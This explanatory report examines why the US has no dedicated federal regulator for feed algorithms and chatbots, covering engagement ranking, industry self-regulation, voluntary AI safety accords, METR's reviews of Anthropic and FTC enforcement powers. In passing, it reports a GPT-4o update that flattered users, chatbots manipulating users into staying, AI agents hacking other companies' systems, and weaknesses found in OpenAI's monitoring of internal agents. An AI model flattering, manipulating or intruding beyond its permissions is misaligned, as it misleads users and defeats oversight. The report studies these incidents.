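# Why the United States has no dedicated regulator for interactive algorithms, and what the proposals for a federal agency would do

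## What interactive algorithms are and what a regulator would do

An interactive algorithm is a computer program that responds to individual people and affects what they see or do. Examples include TikTok's feed, YouTube's recommendations and chatbots such as ChatGPT. No US federal agency has the job of examining these programs the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines new drugs. The companies that run them mostly protect users through rules they write themselves. A dedicated regulator would be a public body with legal power to set rules for these companies, inspect them and punish breaches. Creating one would take an act of Congress.

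### How a program trained on engagement comes to affect people

A social media platform holds far more posts than any user will read, so a program puts them in order. For each post it estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching. Engineers give each of these actions a weight. The program multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

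score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now called X, released a rebuilt version on January 19, 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The new code predicts fifteen user actions, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* explains that unfriendly actions, such as blocking, carry negative weights, so a post ranks lower if the user is likely to block its author.

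Engagement is the general name for measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies and minutes watched. Companies' broader aims are revenue and contented users who come back. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that these aims do not help a program decide which post to show next, because nobody can trace one such choice to its long-run effect. A click registers immediately, so companies use engagement as a stand-in for those aims. Engagement is also close to what companies sell. A separate essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that session length and return visits represent attention that advertisers will pay for.

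The substitute can have bad effects that no one intended. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualized thumbnails spread. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the angry and partisan material, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

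Users' responses then go back into the system as training data, creating a feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this loop through a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform that was trying to reduce late-night use. The platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity material than they would have liked. It had little data on their interest because people cannot respond to videos they never see. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender kept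 serving related videos afterwards.

Random assignment makes the rise hard to dispute. The explanation for it is an inference from the platform's logs, and an awkward one, because it implies that the feed got better at finding things people would watch. Whether this harmed them depends on what they gave up to watch more, which engagement figures don't measure.

Companion chatbots, which talk with a user as a friend or partner might, raise the same problem. A company can train one on ratings, conversation length or whether the user returns. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classes any chatbot output that steers people toward prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction as manipulative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. Its first study found manipulative replies. Its second tested whether such replies keep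 people on the app after they meant to leave, and whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment explains the effect. The reason would matter to a regulator, since a person who stays for enjoyment has at least gained something.

A hypothetical video app scores each clip by taking 10 times the chance that the user will like it and adding the expected minutes of viewing multiplied by a weight of 0.3. Clip A has a 30% chance of a like and an expected two minutes of viewing, so it scores 3.6. Clip B has a 10% chance of a like and an expected six minutes, so it scores 2.8 and ranks below clip A. The company then raises the weight on watch time from 0.3 to 1. Clip A now scores 5 and clip B scores 7, so clip B ranks first. Similar changes happen across the app, and daily use rises. The new weight counts as a success in the company's A/B test, which compares users on the old ranking with users on the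 new one. Some teenagers also sleep less, an effect that the test did not measure and nobody at the company chose.

### Critch and Russell's comparison with food and drugs

Critch and Russell, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew the comparison with the FDA in *TASRA* (2023). The paper sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable, and illustrates them with fictional stories. In one, an email assistant suggests replies and learns from the suggestions users send. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about giving offense, so it teaches a large part of the population to be guarded and touchy. The developers measure how much people use the product but never ask them how they feel.

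Critch and Russell cite the regulation of lead in food as a precedent for dealing with such harms. Small amounts of lead can slowly damage mental health, but consumers cannot protect themselves because they can't notice it in any particular meal. The FDA can protect them because it classifies and tests products and requires shops and pharmacies to keep legible records. Critch and Russell write that the United States has no body of comparable reach for algorithms, and that technology companies follow internal policies "with little external oversight". They conclude that interactive algorithms will eventually need regulation like that for food and drugs, with continual examination of their effects on people.

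They argue this by analogy and do not survey what companies do internally. The absence of a regulator is easier to confirm, and it has continued since the paper was published. Senators discussed a federal agency in 2023 hearings, but in September 2026 Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had still done little to rein in the AI industry.

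Critch and Russell suggest two ways for an agency to decide which algorithms to examine. The first is to require companies to describe their products in a notation like the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard way for engineers to diagram a computer system, including the points where people interact with it. Officials could then sort the products into classes, as they do with foods and drugs. The second is to start oversight whenever a company uses a great deal of computing power. Companies would file auditable reports on their computing, much as they already do for money or controlled substances. Critch and Russell cite thresholds that Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, had proposed to a Senate committee that April: clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable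 numbers inside a model).

Officials can check a computing threshold without judging anyone's product. It would cover the largest AI models but probably miss the video app, whose engineers changed one number in a formula and needed no extra computing. The classification scheme matters more for that kind of harm, and Critch and Russell only sketch it.

### What the FDA does, and the five powers behind it

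The FDA's work on a drug begins with a legal definition. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case about a fictional diabetes company, says that a drug is, among other things, an article intended to treat or prevent disease, or one other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". This definition depends heavily on intent. A similar definition of regulated algorithms would not cover the video app, because nobody intended it to affect sleep.

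Testing comes next, and the company does most of it. It studies the compound in the laboratory and in animals, sends FDA the results with a plan for human trials, and waits 30 days while FDA decides whether the first trial would expose people to unreasonable risk. If it would, FDA can stop the trial with a "clinical hold". Phase 1 trials look mainly at safety, Phase 2 trials at dose and early signs of benefit, and the large Phase 3 trials supply the main evidence for approval. During the trials, the company must report a suspected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days. FDA generally wants at least two well-controlled trials that show the drug works, and the main outcome must matter to patients.

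Even a good main outcome measure can miss side effects. The accepted measure for type 2 diabetes is a blood test of average sugar levels, but in 2008 the FDA began asking makers of diabetes drugs for additional data on heart risk. Similarly, the video app's measure of success will not show its effects on sleep, so someone has to require the company to look for them.

The company then applies for approval. In 2022, the fee for an application with clinical data was more than $3.1 million. FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete and, for a new compound under standard review, aims to finish ten months after that. Meanwhile, inspectors visit trial sites, about 700 a year across all products, to interview staff and look at study records and patients' charts. Other inspectors check the factories. FDA then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the application's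 problems, which the company can fix before applying again.

FDA continues to supervise a drug after approving it. Trials cannot reveal everything about a drug's safety, as Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* explains, so companies must keep reporting problems and FDA may require further studies. If a drug on the market proves dangerous, the company usually recalls it, often at FDA's request. FDA can back up that request by withdrawing its approval or going to court.

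Five separate powers are at work in this procedure, and each has a counterpart for the video app.

| Power | How FDA uses it | What it could mean for the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Sets binding requirements for trials and safety reports | A rule that companies must check effects on minors' sleep |
| Approving in advance | Keeps a drug off the market until the evidence satisfies its reviewers | The new weight waits until the agency agrees to it |
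| Inspecting | Visits trial sites and factories and reads the records | Officials read the A/B test results and interview the engineers |
| Testing | Requires trials and reviews the data | A randomized comparison of the two rankings, with hours of sleep as an outcome |
| Punishing | Withdraws approval or takes the company to court | A fine, or an order to restore the old weight |

Congress can give an agency some of these powers and withhold the rest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, writes AI standards that companies may ignore. Inspection can also achieve little without rules. In a story by Critch and Russell, a company's automated A/B testing learns to make users create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. An outside audit finds nothing because the system is too opaque to analyze and no regulation requires the company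 to make it intelligible. Whether drug-style testing suits software that changes every week is a harder question, and it depends on more than legal powers.

### How Congress creates an agency

Congress creates a federal agency by passing a statute, as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) notes. The statute sets out the agency's job, powers and leadership. Agencies have traditionally been either executive agencies or independent commissions. An executive agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the Department of Health and Human Services, answers to the president through a head whom the president can dismiss at any time. An independent commission has several members, and its statute lets the president remove them only for cause.

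A commission has run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection and competition agency, since 1914. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and under the statute the president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the restriction violates the separation of powers. The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and sues them. The Court also overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners.

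The Federal Reserve is so far an exception. In *Trump v. Cook* a 5–4 majority placed it among bodies that do not exercise executive power, according to DLA Piper (2026). A commission that wrote rules for algorithms and punished companies would be much more like the FTC. Congress could still give it several members, fixed terms and seats for both parties, but could no longer count on members keeping their seats if a president wanted to remove them. The National Law Review reported that the FTC was down to two commissioners, both from the president's party.

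Algorithms are subject to the law even without a dedicated regulator. The FTC administers about 80 statutes covering almost every part of the economy, including companies that run feeds or chatbots. Privacy laws in California and the European Union also apply, though Critch and Russell worry that rules with limited territory may determine only where harmful algorithms operate. Officials might investigate the video app if parents complained, but no federal agency is responsible for routinely examining how a change in its ranking affected users.

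## How companies protect users by their own rules

No agency checks the video app's new ranking before it reaches users, so any checking happens inside the company. Large platforms employ policy writers, researchers and moderators, and they review many changes to a feed before launch. But each company designs its own checks, and it can usually skip one or ignore the result without breaking the law.

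### From written policy to launch on a social platform

To protect users, a platform first publishes rules on what they may post, such as bans on threats, and keeps longer guidelines for the staff who apply them. Ranking depends more on the metrics engineers choose than on these rules. A team has a goal metric that it tries to raise and guardrail metrics that it must not worsen. The video app's goal is daily use, and a guardrail could be the share of people who uninstall the app. Users' sleep could be another guardrail if there were a way to measure it.

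The team then tests the change, usually with an A/B test on a small share of users. At the launch review, managers, engineers and sometimes lawyers or policy staff look at the results and decide whether to release it to everyone. After launch, automated classifiers scan posts for material that breaks the written policy. They remove it, lower its rank or send it to a human moderator. A senior executive can overrule any of these decisions.

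Outsiders rarely see this process, but they got an unusually full view in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave many internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and federal officials. She later testified in the Senate.

Some of the documents concern a change that Facebook made to its feed in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said it would encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a "significant" comment 30. Before further adjustments, a long, angry comment was therefore worth as much as 30 likes.

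Facebook's researchers later found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they posted to suit the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The estimate had no comparison group, and Polish politics may have turned angrier for other reasons. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, but the ranking weights favored argument whether or not anyone at the company wanted more of it.

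Facebook's staff also proposed that the company stop giving extra weight to posts that the system predicted would be reshared in long chains. The company tried this on political and health information, where it reduced the spread of false material. In April 2020, after a meeting with Zuckerberg, an employee reported that the chief executive did not want to extend the change broadly if it materially reduced the interaction measure, which was the company's goal metric.

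Facebook also studied harm to teenagers. In its surveys, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that the research could not establish cause, and that on 11 of 12 problems, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both replies are fair. Surveys like these can help a company identify possible harms, but measuring the product's effect requires something closer to a randomized comparison.

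The choice of measurement matters just as much in automated enforcement. Facebook employees estimated internally that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. Facebook answered that hate speech made up only about 0.05% of what people viewed. Both figures could be right, since a platform can miss nearly all its hate speech and still show little of it if hate speech is a small share of all posts. Facebook also gave special handling to at least 5.8 million prominent accounts in 2020 through a program called XCheck, which let some users break the rules without the usual penalties.

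### How an AI developer decides what to release

AI developers publish rules for their models' behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Training makes a model more likely to follow these rules but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the developer also has to test what the model does.

Separate safety frameworks cover AI models' most dangerous abilities. The developer sets thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models against them, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

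A company's internal review can approve rules that fail to protect users. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), described more than 200 pages of internal guidelines on acceptable chatbot behavior. The guidelines permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

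A few months earlier, the experiment and the launch review had both failed at OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it relied on the favorable results and released the update.

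The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It said the launch was a mistake and that it would in future let concerns about behavior block a release even when the A/B results were good. Nobody had set up a way to measure the harm, just as nobody had when the video app changed the weight.

To protect minors, a company has to know which of its users are minors. Children can type in a false birth date, so companies have begun to estimate age from how people use a product. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building such a system for ChatGPT and would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age. That month it also introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The teenager can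 unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice.

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, academic researchers and child safety groups, used test accounts to examine 47 of Instagram's safety tools. Thirty (64%) no longer existed or were ineffective, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as described. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts. Some of the groups behind the report campaign for stricter laws. Rating a tool's effectiveness also took some judgment, because the testers marked tools down when they were easy to get around, but checking whether an advertised tool still existed took much less.

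### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more had joined by the following summer. One promise was to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to models more powerful than any then released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

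In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies against the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

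A company that scored zero may protect its weights well but publish nothing about it. This is a weakness in the study, but it also points to one in the commitments. Outsiders could grade only what the companies chose to disclose, and a low grade had no legal consequence.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a more detailed promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The commitment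 includes four layers of control inside each company, a clause on shared standards and another on future law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

| Clause | What the companies promise | What remains up to them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How much risk is acceptable |
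| Internal checking team | To give a team the power to confirm that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside evaluator | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Whom to choose and how much to show them |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | How quickly to act |
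| Regular meetings | To update safety standards together as models improve | What the standards require |
| Future law | No duty, only a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" | Whether to support a particular bill |

The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no fine or loss of license. Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Outside the accord, a company caught breaking its word could lose customers, and the FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise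 as deception.

Reactions differed on whether this was enough. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

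The accord also doesn't cover feed algorithms, even though Meta signed it. Its promises concern frontier models (the most capable general AI systems) and dangers such as hacking and weapons. A company can keep all these promises and still give watch time more weight in its feed without anyone's permission.

More pledges followed in November, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In December several developers accepted ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

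### Outside review by permission

Anthropic had already begun to do what the accord's clause on outside evaluators asks. On October 15 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It reasoned that an evaluator could study the private evidence and publish conclusions.

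Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. According to a Ukrainian account of the announcement (Sizov, 2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publications but kept the right to require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR could state publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

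On November 5, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could leave less time to find out whether each new model is safe. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's own figures on headcount, AI use, computing power and benchmark scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely explore the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

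METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

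METR also criticized its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

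In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small to provide much evidence and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

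But the public cannot check METR's November estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it described in October. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

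Anthropic's comparison to bank examiners is weakest on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged some of these problems, disclosing that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. The reviews show that METR will publicly embarrass a company it reviews, but they do not answer the objection about authority, because METR needs the company's agreement to return.

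### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

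The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company that gives outside evaluators access still needs rules about what its employees may send them, and an employee can break those rules out of concern for safety. Deciding whether the dismissals were fair would require the messages, the policies and the record of how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before. A regulator with the power to inspect could demand all three. The effect on colleagues may not depend on who was right, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow can stay silent.

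METR had also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examining how the company monitors its internal AI agents, and they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### The case for self-regulation

Companies can act faster than agencies, understand their products better, and already hold the data, which are serious advantages when software changes every week. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model after three days, when an agency would barely have begun an investigation. Facebook's researchers used data that no outsider had to work out what was wrong with reshares. Anthropic could show METR evidence that it was unwilling to show competitors. A public inspector would have to earn the same trust or compel disclosure.

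The record supports all three advantages, but they depend heavily on the company wanting to use them. OpenAI acted quickly once users were complaining in public, and Meta removed its rules on romantic chats with children once a reporter had asked about them. Facebook's staff had identified the problem and found a partial remedy, but the company did not extend the remedy where it threatened the interaction measure.

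This record probably makes self-regulation look worse than it is. When a launch review quietly stops a bad product, no scandal follows, and whistleblowers seldom leak documents about reviews that worked, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. A company that wanted credit for such decisions could publish its experiments and the launches it turned down, but few do so regularly.

The other difficulty with self-regulation is financial pressure. Roll Call reported that when Trump was asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The same day, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock offerings in history would hold themselves back at the expense of their share price. Even an honest, careful company may worry that a less careful one will take its customers.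 OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Some of the companies seem to accept that they need a common overseer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is private and funded by the brokerage industry, but it can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

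## What existing federal agencies can do about an algorithm

When a company's own checks fail, the FTC is the federal agency most likely to step in. It has no specific statute on ranking or recommendation to enforce. Its main consumer protection power dates from 1938, when Congress gave it authority over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which applies to video feeds as it does to other consumer products. Several other agencies supervise algorithms that make particular decisions, such as who gets a loan.

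### Deception and unfairness

According to the FTC's summary of its enforcement powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that matters to the consumer's decision. The agency does not have to prove intent to mislead. In a simple case, it can prove deception by comparing an advertised figure with a measured one. Workado advertised its tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing put the figure at 53%, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

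An unfairness claim doesn't require a false statement, so it fits algorithms trained on engagement better than a deception claim does. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. All three are hard to prove for a feed. The FTC wrote in a 1980 policy statement that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. People can usually close an app, and most of them get something they like from it.

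In practice, companies that make promises run a greater legal risk than companies that don't. If Instagram advertises a safety tool for teenagers that no longer exists, as Béjar's testers reported, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the product. It can't make that comparison for a competitor that never offered such a tool.

### From investigation to penalty

FTC staff usually begin an investigation in private. They get documents, testimony or written answers by sending a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.

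The FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Her source said the agency also planned to compel top AI executives to testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands. Unlike METR, which could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it, the FTC can go to court to enforce its demands.

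If the FTC's commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. A company that settles signs a consent order without admitting liability. The public then normally has 30 days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint, the case goes before an FTC administrative law judge, then the commissioners, and then a federal appeals court.

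Once an order is final, the FTC can ask a court to fine the company for each violation of the order, currently more than $50,000 apiece. But the FTC Act sets no fine for the unfair or deceptive practice that led to the order. The usual justification is that "unfair" is too vague for a company to know in advance exactly what the law forbids.

A company can be fined for a first offense if it broke a more specific law. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent, which a 2010 statute forbids. Disney agreed to pay $10 million under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) over the collection of children's data from YouTube videos. No comparable federal statute covers the weights an algorithm uses to rank posts in a feed.

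Until 2021, the FTC could at least make many first offenders give money back. It would ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and the court would also order refunds. For forty years, this route produced the overwhelming majority of refunds in the agency's fraud cases, according to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Then, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court reviewed a lower court's order that a payday lender pay $1.27 billion, and held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize such payments.

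The FTC can still seek refunds for an ordinary unfair or deceptive practice, but it must first win its administrative case and wait for any appeals to end. It then has to sue again and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Raising a ranking weight after a successful A/B test would seldom meet that standard. The FTC has asked Congress to restore the old power, and *FTC Oversight Hearing*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports support from both parties. Refunds would matter less for a free app because its users have paid nothing.

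### Why FTC rules take years

A company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can owe penalties for a first violation, so a rule on feeds would close much of this gap. Most federal agencies can write a rule by publishing a proposal, considering public comments and explaining their decision. The FTC must do considerably more to write a rule on unfair or deceptive practices.

In 1975 Congress confirmed that the FTC could write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but required procedures that partly resemble a trial. The agency must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, and it must define the practice specifically. It must also offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination.

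The FTC then proposed 16 rules in one 12-month stretch, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods during children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that this would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) reused the phrase in discussing the FTC and AI. Congress at one point refused to fund the agency. In 1980 it blocked the children's advertising rule and added more steps to the FTC's rulemaking, including advance notice before a proposal and a cost-benefit analysis for major rules.

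*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2016) compares how long the FTC took to complete or abandon rules under these procedures, and calls for their removal. One rule, on abusive terms in consumer loans, took from 1975 to 1984. AEI puts more of the blame on the FTC's proposals, which it says lacked systematic evidence and a clear theory of why the practices were illegal. Both explanations can be true, and a rule on feeds would be vulnerable to both problems because the evidence on harm is disputed and the companies own most of the relevant data.

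The FTC can make rules faster when its target is narrow. It began work on a rule against hidden fees in late 2022, and the rule took effect in May 2025, though only for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a broader rule on subscriptions because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the 1980 law required. The agency started again in March 2026 with an advance notice. The FTC removed delays it had imposed on itself in 2021, but only Congress can remove the steps in the statute.

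### What the FTC has ordered

The FTC has used consent orders to demand much more than an end to the original offense. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over misleading statements about privacy. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order and to accept a new 20-year order. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, accept an outside assessor and have Zuckerberg certify its compliance. It also had to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch and record its decisions.

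The 2019 order therefore made part of the company's launch review a legal requirement. A change to Facebook's ranking might have to go through this review, but the reviewers would look for misuse of personal data rather than for harms such as lost sleep. The two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it did too little to change the business model behind the violations.

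The FTC has also made companies destroy algorithms. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled claims that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. It had to delete the models it had built with those photos, but paid no fine. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million for allegedly violating COPPA.

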